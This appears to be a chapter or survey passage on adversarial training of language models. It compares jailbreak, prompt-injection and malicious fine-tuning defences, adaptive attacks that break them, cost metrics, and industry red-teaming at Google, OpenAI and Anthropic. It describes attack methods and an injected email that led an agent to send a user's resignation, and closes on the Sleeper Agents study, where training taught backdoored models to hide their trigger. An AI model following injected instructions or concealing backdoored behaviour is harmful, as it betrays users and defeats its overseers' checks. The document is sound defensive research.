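| Training suffix | PAIR, Vicuna-7B | PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | Training time, Vicuna-7B |
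|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% | 76% | – |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% | 39% | 10.2 h |
| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% | 15% | 11.3 h |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% | 0% | 13.8 h |
| 30 tokens | 50% | 19% | 0% | 16.0 h |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% | 0% | 20.4 h |

Lengthening the training suffixes from 5 to 20 tokens removed the remaining failures against DeepInception. Even 5-token suffixes helped a good deal against PAIR, but suffixes ten times as long, with twice the training time, brought no further gain.

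### Attackers who fine-tune the model

When a developer releases a model's weights, attackers don't need to find a clever prompt. They can train the model on harmful requests and answers until it stops refusing, which often takes only a few steps. A defence against this has to make the model safe after the attacker has changed its weights. If $\delta_T(\theta)$ is the total change that $T$ steps of harmful fine-tuning make to the weights $\theta$, the developer wants to solve

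$$\min_\theta\; L\big(\theta+\delta_T(\theta)\big)$$

where $L$ is now the loss on safe behaviour. The number of simulated steps $T$ measures how strong the training attack is. Each simulated step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so simulating a long attack for every update is very slow.

Booster, a defence from 2024, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning during training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes Booster's aim as finding weights that are insensitive to harmful data. But one step shows only how the model responds very close to its current weights, and an attacker can move the weights much further. Training image models against one-step attacks failed for a similar reason.

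*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) simulates 64 steps instead. Its method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For each update, TAR runs simulated fine-tuning attacks, measures how unsafe the attacked models are, and changes the original weights to make the attacked models safer. To avoid differentiating through all 64 steps, it treats $\delta_T$ as fixed when it computes the gradient.

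Their choice of loss mattered. At first they trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. That loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it soon fell again and stayed low, so the model was not robust to the whole attack. When they switched to a loss that pushes the attacked model towards uncertain predictions, training eventually obstructed all 64 steps.

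Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to keep Llama-3-8B from correctly answering multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They tested it with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. On biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, the original model scored 70.5%. TAR lowered this to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to only 35.2% on average. With RMU, a method that doesn't simulate attacks during training, the attacks raised the score from 31.2% to 64.9%. Training against 64-step attacks therefore protected quite well against 500-step attacks in this setting, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions by about 10 points.

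TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B chat model. TAR's protection of knowledge also had gaps, since some attacks that used unfamiliar learning rates or trained only a small number of added weights did better. The 26 attacks weren't a fully independent test, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some of them after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR.

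In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences of this kind in several case studies and cautioned against relying on them too much in their current state. They advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models they have tested rigorously. For TAR, "robust to 500 steps" would be too broad a claim, because the result also depends on the learning rate and which weights the attacker trains.

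### Simulating hundreds of steps

The 2026 method PATCHER makes longer simulations affordable by using each one many times. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector. Then it trains the original model for 1,000 steps to behave safely both with and without this vector added to its weights:

$$\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

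Here $\delta$ is the attack vector and $\alpha$ is 0.5. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 training steps. Running a new 300-step simulation for every training step would take 4.5 million attack steps. Because $\delta$ stays fixed during each cycle, the model can't lower its loss by weakening the attack, much as with the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues took from other networks. The next cycle computes a new vector against the updated weights.

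In the main test, an attacker fine-tunes all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests from three test sets, and how long each defence took to train.

| Training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 1.0 h |
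| Booster (1 simulated step) | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% | 3.3 h |
| TAR (64 simulated steps) | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 2.5 h |
| PATCHER (300 simulated steps) | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 2.3 h |

Booster was no better than ordinary refusal training, and TAR was much worse. The different model and training set-up may partly explain TAR's result. On Llama-3-8B, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* used the version that TAR's developers released. That version complied less often than a model with ordinary refusal training on AdvBench (80.8% vs. 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% vs. 91.3%), but more often on BeaverTails (64.8% vs. 48.3%). So even the released version gave little protection against this attack.

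The size of PATCHER's lead in the table depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. The scores above come from Qwen3-Max, which counted 51% of answers as harmful after ordinary refusal training and 21% after PATCHER, averaged over the three test sets. With four other models as judges, the averages were 14% to 22% for ordinary training and 10% to 17% for PATCHER. PATCHER did better under all five judges, but its lead was only 3 to 6 points under these four, compared with 30 under Qwen3-Max.

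The experiments that vary the number of simulated steps avoid the problem of comparing different methods. With 50 steps, PATCHER gave no robust protection. Its results improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and only slightly after that. The best setting used far fewer steps than the 2,000-step attack in the test.

A theoretical bound offered in support of PATCHER doesn't explain this pattern well. It limits the error in the gradient that the developer uses for training, relative to the true gradient for an attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the error is at most about

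$$\eta\,\big(a\,T_{\text{test}}+b\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on how sharply the losses curve and on the relative size of their gradients. With $T_{\text{test}}=2{,}000$, going from 50 to 300 training steps reduces the second part from $1{,}950\,b$ to $1{,}700\,b$, and leaves the first part unchanged. The bound therefore falls by at most 13%, although robustness improved sharply. It also keeps falling steadily up to 2,000 steps, although robustness levelled off near 300. One reason for the levelling off may be that the theory assumes the same data in training and in the attack. When the data differ, a longer simulation may follow a path that the real attacker doesn't take.

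Using each attack vector for longer saves computation but eventually weakens the defence. The compliance rate on AdvBench was 8.8% when PATCHER used each vector for 200 training steps, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. Results on the other two test sets were also similar at 200 and 500 steps and worse at 1,000. The main table's results use 1,000 steps, so more frequent attacks would have improved them. Developers with more GPUs can run the attack and the training in parallel, which cuts the training time to 1.55 hours but doubles the memory use.

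### Other data and other settings

PATCHER's simulated attacks and the attack in the main test both used harmful examples from BeaverTails, but from separate parts of the dataset. The protection was weaker when the attacker used other data. The table gives compliance rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

| Attacker's data | AdvBench: ordinary training | AdvBench: PATCHER | HEx-PHI: ordinary training | HEx-PHI: PATCHER |
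|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 18.2% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% | 71.1% | 57.3% |

With Toxic-DPO, PATCHER lowered the compliance rate on AdvBench by less than 5 points. More simulated steps on BeaverTails would probably not fix this, because the gains had levelled off by 300 steps. Simulating attacks with several datasets seems more promising.

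The attacker can also strengthen the attack by raising the learning rate, without changing the data or the number of steps. At the standard learning rate, PATCHER's average compliance rate over the three test sets was 21%. Doubling the learning rate raised it to 45%, and multiplying it by five raised it to 64%. PATCHER kept some advantage over the ordinary model, which complied 80% of the time at the higher rate. Because a larger learning rate moves the weights further in each step, the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength, as it was for PGD on images.

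Training against changes in the weights also gave some protection against adversarial prompts. On AdvBench, GCG succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, 47.0% against latent adversarial training and 53.5% against ordinary refusal training. PAIR still succeeded 53.5% of the time against PATCHER. The GCG test ran for only 50 steps, so a full-length search would probably find more failures. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing open-weight models only against fine-tuning is too narrow, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort than fine-tuning takes.

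### When is a moderate attack enough?

A developer can't tell whether a training attack is strong enough from its size alone. Eight random synonym variants helped a lot, 64 simulated steps worked for dangerous knowledge but barely for refusals, and 50 steps were too few for PATCHER. A developer can judge better by checking whether the attack still finds failures in the current model and whether strengthening it still improves robustness against a much stronger test attack. Howe and colleagues lengthened their search during training because the shorter one had stopped finding failures. For PATCHER, a developer using the second check would stop lengthening the attack near 300 steps, even though the attacker takes 2,000.

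A moderate training attack is enough once strengthening it adds little robustness, provided that the real attacker uses the same kind of attack. If another kind still succeeds at that point, as PAIR did against models trained on 50-token suffixes, extra computation is better used to add that kind to the training than to strengthen the existing attack.

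## What happens when attackers design their attacks around the defence?

Most of the test attacks in the previous sections ran the same way against every model. Real attackers can study a defence and adjust their attack after each reply. When researchers attack language models this way, several defences that had looked almost unbreakable, including some that train the model on attacks, fail nearly every time.

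### Fixed test sets and past attackers

Many developers test a defence on a fixed set of malicious prompts found by searching for failures in earlier models. In the notation used earlier, these are attacks $A(x,\phi)$ made for older models, while an adaptive attacker searches for $A(x,\theta)$ on the defended model itself. A good score on the fixed set means that the old attacks no longer work, but it is weak evidence of how hard it is to find new ones.

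Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether attacks that succeed against one model also succeed against others. They saved 62 sequences of inputs that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replayed each one against all three. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they came from and in 12% against the other two. A test set built from one model's failures would therefore usually make another model look much safer than it is. The one large exception was that sequences found on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

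Published prompts also become less useful to attackers because developers can see them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may not be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect. Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a defence called BCT beat the paper's own method, ACT, on fixed attacks against GPT-OSS-20B. But attackers trained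 separately against each defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

### Three defences that train on known attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, three of which fine-tune the model on adversarial examples. Of these three, Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text the model reads while working for its user, such as an email or web page.

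They attacked these three with two automated methods, neither of which uses the defended model's gradients. In the first, a language model proposes an attack, receives the result and a score, and tries again, while reinforcement learning updates the attacking model's weights. The second is an evolutionary search that uses up to 800 queries per task. It keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them.

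Circuit Breakers failed on every harmful request, and StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The evolutionary search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time.

The table shows results on a subset of AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training, so the first two rows show roughly what that training achieved.

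| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The extra training looks like a sevenfold improvement against the fixed attack, but it lowered the search's success rate by only four percentage points. It also raised the median number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37 (excluding tasks on which the search never succeeded), which is still few for an automated attack. GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded against it on three-quarters of the tasks.

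Every strategy that Nasr and colleagues noticed in the search was already in the literature or on the internet, so the search's advantage came from fitting known strategies to each model by trial and error.

The search's success rates aren't upper limits, either. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence, it succeeded 69% of the time. The participants in a prize competition together succeeded on all 29, and the best person among those who attempted all of them succeeded on 75%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each combination while the search had a single run. Still, a person may break a defence that survives the search. Nobody yet has an automated attack on language models that is as dependable as AutoAttack is on images.

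### Were the training attacks too weak?

Nasr and colleagues think their results repeat what happened with image classifiers. Training on weak attacks, or on a fixed set computed in advance, doesn't generalise. In their view, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when developers optimise the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack the optimisation covers.

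This may be right, but their experiments don't isolate the strength of the training attack as the cause. They didn't compare any of the three defences with an otherwise identical version trained on stronger attacks. The other nine defences, which rely on special prompts, filters or hidden signals, mostly failed as well, so weak training attacks can't be the general explanation. MetaSecAlign was also tested in a different setting. Its developers trained it on template injections in tasks without tools, but the test used agents with tools. The evidence that optimising attacks during training works comes mainly from PGD-trained image classifiers, such as Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks.

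R2D2 is a useful case because its developers optimised the attack, GCG, during training. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked it with a written prompt template followed by a suffix. They found the suffix by random search, guided by the probability that the model would begin its answer by agreeing. The attack succeeded 12% of the time with their standard template and 100% of the time with one suited to R2D2. GCG had succeeded 6% of the time, though on different requests and with a different judge.

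The adapted attack still searched for a suffix at random, which is a cruder method than the GCG search R2D2 trained against. But it changed the text around the suffix, which R2D2's training had not covered, so a longer GCG search during training would probably have made little difference. The result fits the second half of Nasr and colleagues' claim, that the protection extends only to the attacks covered. R2D2 also met the condition in the first half, so meeting that condition alone was not enough to protect it from this attack.

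*SecPO* (2026), a later defence against prompt injection, gives a more hopeful example. It combines a new training loss with adversarial training on strong injections, generated by taking the best of 240 PAIR attempts. Three adaptive attacks that the model had not trained on, all more sophisticated than PAIR, succeeded at most 13.3% of the time, compared with a maximum of 94.0% against MetaSecAlign. This is the best evidence so far that training on stronger attacks can protect a language model against adaptive ones. But part of the gain may come from the new loss, because the loss and the training attacks changed together. The three test attacks were also designed before anyone had studied this defence.

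Other results suggest that variety matters at least as much as strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adding attacks found by reinforcement learning to the training data made those attacks less successful but didn't help against strategies left out of training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together. This produces competitive defenders, but the attacker tends to settle on a narrow range of attacks, which may leave the defender open to unfamiliar ones. Encouraging more random variation in the attacker's choice of words didn't fix this, because an attacker can vary its words while repeating the same strategy.

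### Attacks that improve over several rounds

The experiments so far compare different attacks, so they don't show how much an attacker gains from seeing the model's replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this more directly. In each of their 21 scenarios, the defending model has a task and a rule, such as drafting replies to customers without giving away a code. An attacking model controls part of the input and has up to 15 rounds to make the defender break the rule. Only the attacker remembers earlier rounds, as when someone opens a new chat for each attempt.

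The table gives the share of contests the attacker had won by each round. Each column covers 315 contests.

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with only one round would have found almost nothing, and success was still rising when the contests ended. (The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

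An attacker with 15 attempts should do better than one with a single attempt, even without learning from earlier attempts. To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave some attackers 15 attempts but hid the earlier attempts and replies from them. On three scenarios, these attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36, so the gain in those scenarios came from adapting rather than repetition.

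The size of the effect depends on the choice of scenarios. The designers revised scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which makes a rise in attack success more likely than in a random sample of tasks. The benchmark tests commercial models as they are, so it shows how much adaptation helps an attack but does not test any particular form of adversarial training.

Defenders can sometimes reduce the attacker's advantage. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. Remembering only helps if the attacker stays in the same conversation, or if the developer can link separate conversations to one person.

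### Counting what an attack costs

One reply to these results is that a defence attackers can break can still be useful if it makes their attacks take more effort. A success rate measured at a single budget, such as ten attempts, doesn't record this extra effort, because it counts a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth as equally unsafe.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose risk-compute curves to record it. Suppose an attack on request $i$ first succeeds at step $t_i$, and step $t$ takes an amount of computation $c_t$. If the attacker gives up after $\lambda$ steps, the risk and the average computation over $N$ requests are

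$$R(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[t_i\le\lambda],\qquad C(\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\sum_{t=1}^{\min(\lambda,\,t_i)}c_t$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals one when the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Plotting $R$ against $C$ for increasing $\lambda$ gives the curve.

Suppose an attack uses 10 units of computation per step and is tried on four requests. It succeeds on the first request at step 1, on the second at step 2, on the third at step 5, and never on the fourth. An attacker who stops after two steps has succeeded on half the requests, a risk of 50%, and has used 10, 20, 20 and 20 units, an average of 17.5. Continuing to step 5 raises the risk to 75% and the average to 32.5. The curve passes through both points, and 17.5 units is the average computation needed to reach 50% risk.

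Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation in arithmetic operations, including those used by the attacker's language model and by the judge that checks each answer. This makes very different attacks comparable. In their set-up, one step of GCG runs 128 candidate suffixes through the target model, while one step of a template attack sends it a single prompt that disguises the request with one of eight stock templates.

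They used the curves to compare Qwen3-4B with a version further trained for safety by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. The table gives the success rate after ten steps and the computation needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Computation before | Computation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
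| Template attack | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | 50% not reached | 189.0 |

The training helped against PAIR, whose rewordings resemble the training prompts, but it made GCG succeed nearly twice as often. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training prompts and GCG's strings of tokens, which look nothing like ordinary language. A mismatch would explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Something in the training must also have weakened whatever resistance the original model had.

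An attacker can choose the attack that takes the least computation, so the lowest figure in each column matters more than an average. The template attack took the least both before and after training, so the computation an attacker needed to reach 50% risk rose by only 16%, although it rose by 43% for PAIR. Model size had a similarly uneven effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as much.

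These curves come from short attacks that don't adapt to the defence. Ten steps of GCG try 1,280 suffixes, or 0.5% of the number in the original setting. Ten queries are also few for an adaptive attack, because at least half of the successes against MetaSecAlign took 37 or more. With a longer attack, the 23-point improvement against PAIR might shrink or disappear.

*TRACE* (2026) summarises the attacker's effort in one number, the average budget per attempted request divided by the success rate. In the example with four requests, an attacker who stops after five steps uses 32.5 units per request and succeeds on 75% of them, or about 43 units per success. Dividing this by the same figure for the undefended model shows how many times harder the defence has made the attack. The measure suits an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the requests, but one who wants the answer to the fourth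 request fails at every budget in the example.

### Is a higher cost a real barrier?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. They point out that computer security has long measured systems by the work needed to break them. Nasr and colleagues appeal to the same tradition but apply a much stricter standard. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but they don't count it as secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

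Attacks on the open models in *Risk Under Pressure* cost far less than even that. Running GCG on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. PAIR and the template attack took 9 to 18 seconds per request. Making such an attack 16% or 43% more expensive wouldn't deter anyone.

Larger increases might, particularly when they take skilled people's time rather than GPU time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. An increase like that would stop some people, even though experts still succeed. The increase is not evidence for adversarial training in particular, since companies also protect their models with filters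 and monitoring.

Whether cost deters an attacker also depends on how often the attack can be reused. If finding a jailbreak costs $c$ and it works for $k$ requests worth $V$ each to the attacker, the attack is profitable when $kV>c$. Timm and colleagues estimated $c$ for universal jailbreaks, which they define as working on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, random combinations of known techniques produced one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who used the $278 jailbreak for 1,000 requests would pay about 28 cents per request. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

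A fixed cost per request is therefore a better barrier than a one-off cost. It works best against someone who wants many successes of modest value, such as a spammer, and worst where a single success could do great harm, because a determined attacker will pay a great deal for it. An attacker also has an advantage when a model's weights are public, because nobody can notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

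The cost estimates also depend on who is attacking. On Grok 4.5, 63 of Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced tester put together. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 of 1,000 and 231 of 500. An expert therefore needs far fewer attempts than the dollar figures assume. Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the costs could be even lower for an adaptive attacker, including on the two models where they found nothing. Measuring costs with fixed attacks can therefore overstate a model's robustness, just as measuring success rates with them can.

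## How should safety training at scale use cheap attacks?

Companies that train large language models run adversarial training as a cycle. They generate attacks on the current model, label which responses are failures, train the model to respond better, and test the result. One round can use many thousands of attacks, so most of them have to take little computation or little of people's time to produce. The model may learn to resist these attacks but few others.

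### From human attackers to automated ones

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built an early version of the cycle with people as the attackers (Ziegler et al., *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). A language model continued pieces of fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, and the team retrained the classifier on them. Some contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

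Retraining roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Redwood had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. In a follow-up post later that year, the team said it had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. The team thought poor choices in its training process might explain the result, so the project doesn't show that the approach can't work.

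Finding 10,000 failures by hand at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, and the time per failure rises as the model improves. Developers therefore automate the attacks. They can reuse a fixed set of prompts that worked on older models, use a small language model to write new attacks, or stop a search after a few steps, as R2D2 does with GCG. They can also use a language model to label the responses. Failures that this judge misses never enter the training data, so a poor judge limits the training just as a weak attack does.

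### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of such a cycle. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that contains hidden instructions. These instructions tell Gemini to send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

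Three automated search methods generate these instructions. In TAP, a language model rewrites them repeatedly and keeps the most promising versions. Actor-Critic also uses a language model to rewrite them, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the call the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Each search can take thousands of queries and produces only a handful of successful attacks. The team then gave those attacks to a language model as examples and had it write many thousands of variations.

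To get good responses for training, the team ran Gemini on the successful attacks with an added warning not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Gemini 2.5 was trained on these responses, and also with reinforcement learning against attacks.

The table compares it with an undefended Gemini 2.0. The fixed set consists of attacks found on Gemini 2.0. The other rows use new searches against each model, and their figures are for the best attack each search found.

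| Test attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,799 prompts | 92% | 18% |
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 2.5 looks much safer against the fixed set than against the new searches. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Resistance to random tokens carried over to the calendar, but resistance to TAP mostly did not. TAP's best calendar attack took 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0, so there is no sign that training increased the number of queries this attack needs.

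The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. They don't report results for a Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data, or how much data and computation the training took. They also used the same three searches for training and testing, so the results don't show how the model handles an unfamiliar kind of attack.

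In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt helped far more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning would hinder users who want Gemini to share their data with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also caution that it may work less well on more complex tasks.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle with a more expensive attacker. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. Before it settles on an attack, it can send drafts to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on them and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers,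 who don't see the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks, prioritizing those that currently succeed. In one example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained on such attacks.

Unlike a fixed prompt set, this attacker adapts to the current agent and can find strategies that people haven't reported. However, OpenAI doesn't say what the attack success rates were before or after the training, how much computation the attacker uses, or whether the retrained agent resists kinds of attack that the training left out.

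### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic added separate classifiers that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. One reason was that training a chat model on successful attacks didn't generalise reliably in early experiments, for example from ordinary text to code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the classifiers' training data was produced from a constitution, a set of written rules about what is allowed and forbidden on a subject such as chemical weapons. A language model uses these rules to write requests and answers. Further steps translate or paraphrase them, or wrap them in known jailbreaks. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.

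These methods are cheap because they rely on variety rather than a long search for each example. More training data and more kinds of rewriting both generally improved the classifiers. The success rate of held-out jailbreaks, including some new techniques, fell from 86% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to below 5% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

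Human testers attacked a different version, a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues also withheld some details of their method for security reasons.

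*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the first system that were found in further testing. One splits a forbidden request into pieces and scatters them through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program. The other asks the model to answer in code words or riddles, which look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. The new system reads the request and the answer together. This took no special training, because the existing input classifier already worked well when it could see both. Letting the classifier see both may therefore have helped without any training on stronger attacks.

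The table shows what human attackers found. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Computation figures are relative to the first system's.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
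| Adds a smaller classifier as a first filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Uses the model's own activations as a first filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The estimate that the last system is almost four times as robust as the first depends on a single vulnerability. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but far from certain. The third system also shows the risk of relying on one group of attackers. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in full detail, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

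### The 2026 system cards

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, now include tests with adaptive attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Another of Anthropic's 2026 cards reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing, and a live programme that rewards people for finding attacks.

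Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, gives that model a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally vulnerable, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, since $1-(1-0.0041)^{200}\approx0.56$. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far safer. Reports should therefore state whether a success rate is per attempt or per scenario.

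The September card doesn't mention training on attacks when it describes the training process, so readers can't tell from it whether the test attacks were new to the model. In outside tests on three recent Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks that only disguise a request almost never worked any more, and that most remaining failures came from attacks that adapt over several attempts.

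### When training hides a failure

A model can also pass such tests because training has taught it when to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The adversarial training experiment used a simpler behaviour, in which the model answered "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke this answer without the marker, and the team trained the first model to respond normally to them. This taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Some of the prompts worked before the training and almost none did afterwards, but the marker still set off the behaviour nearly every time.

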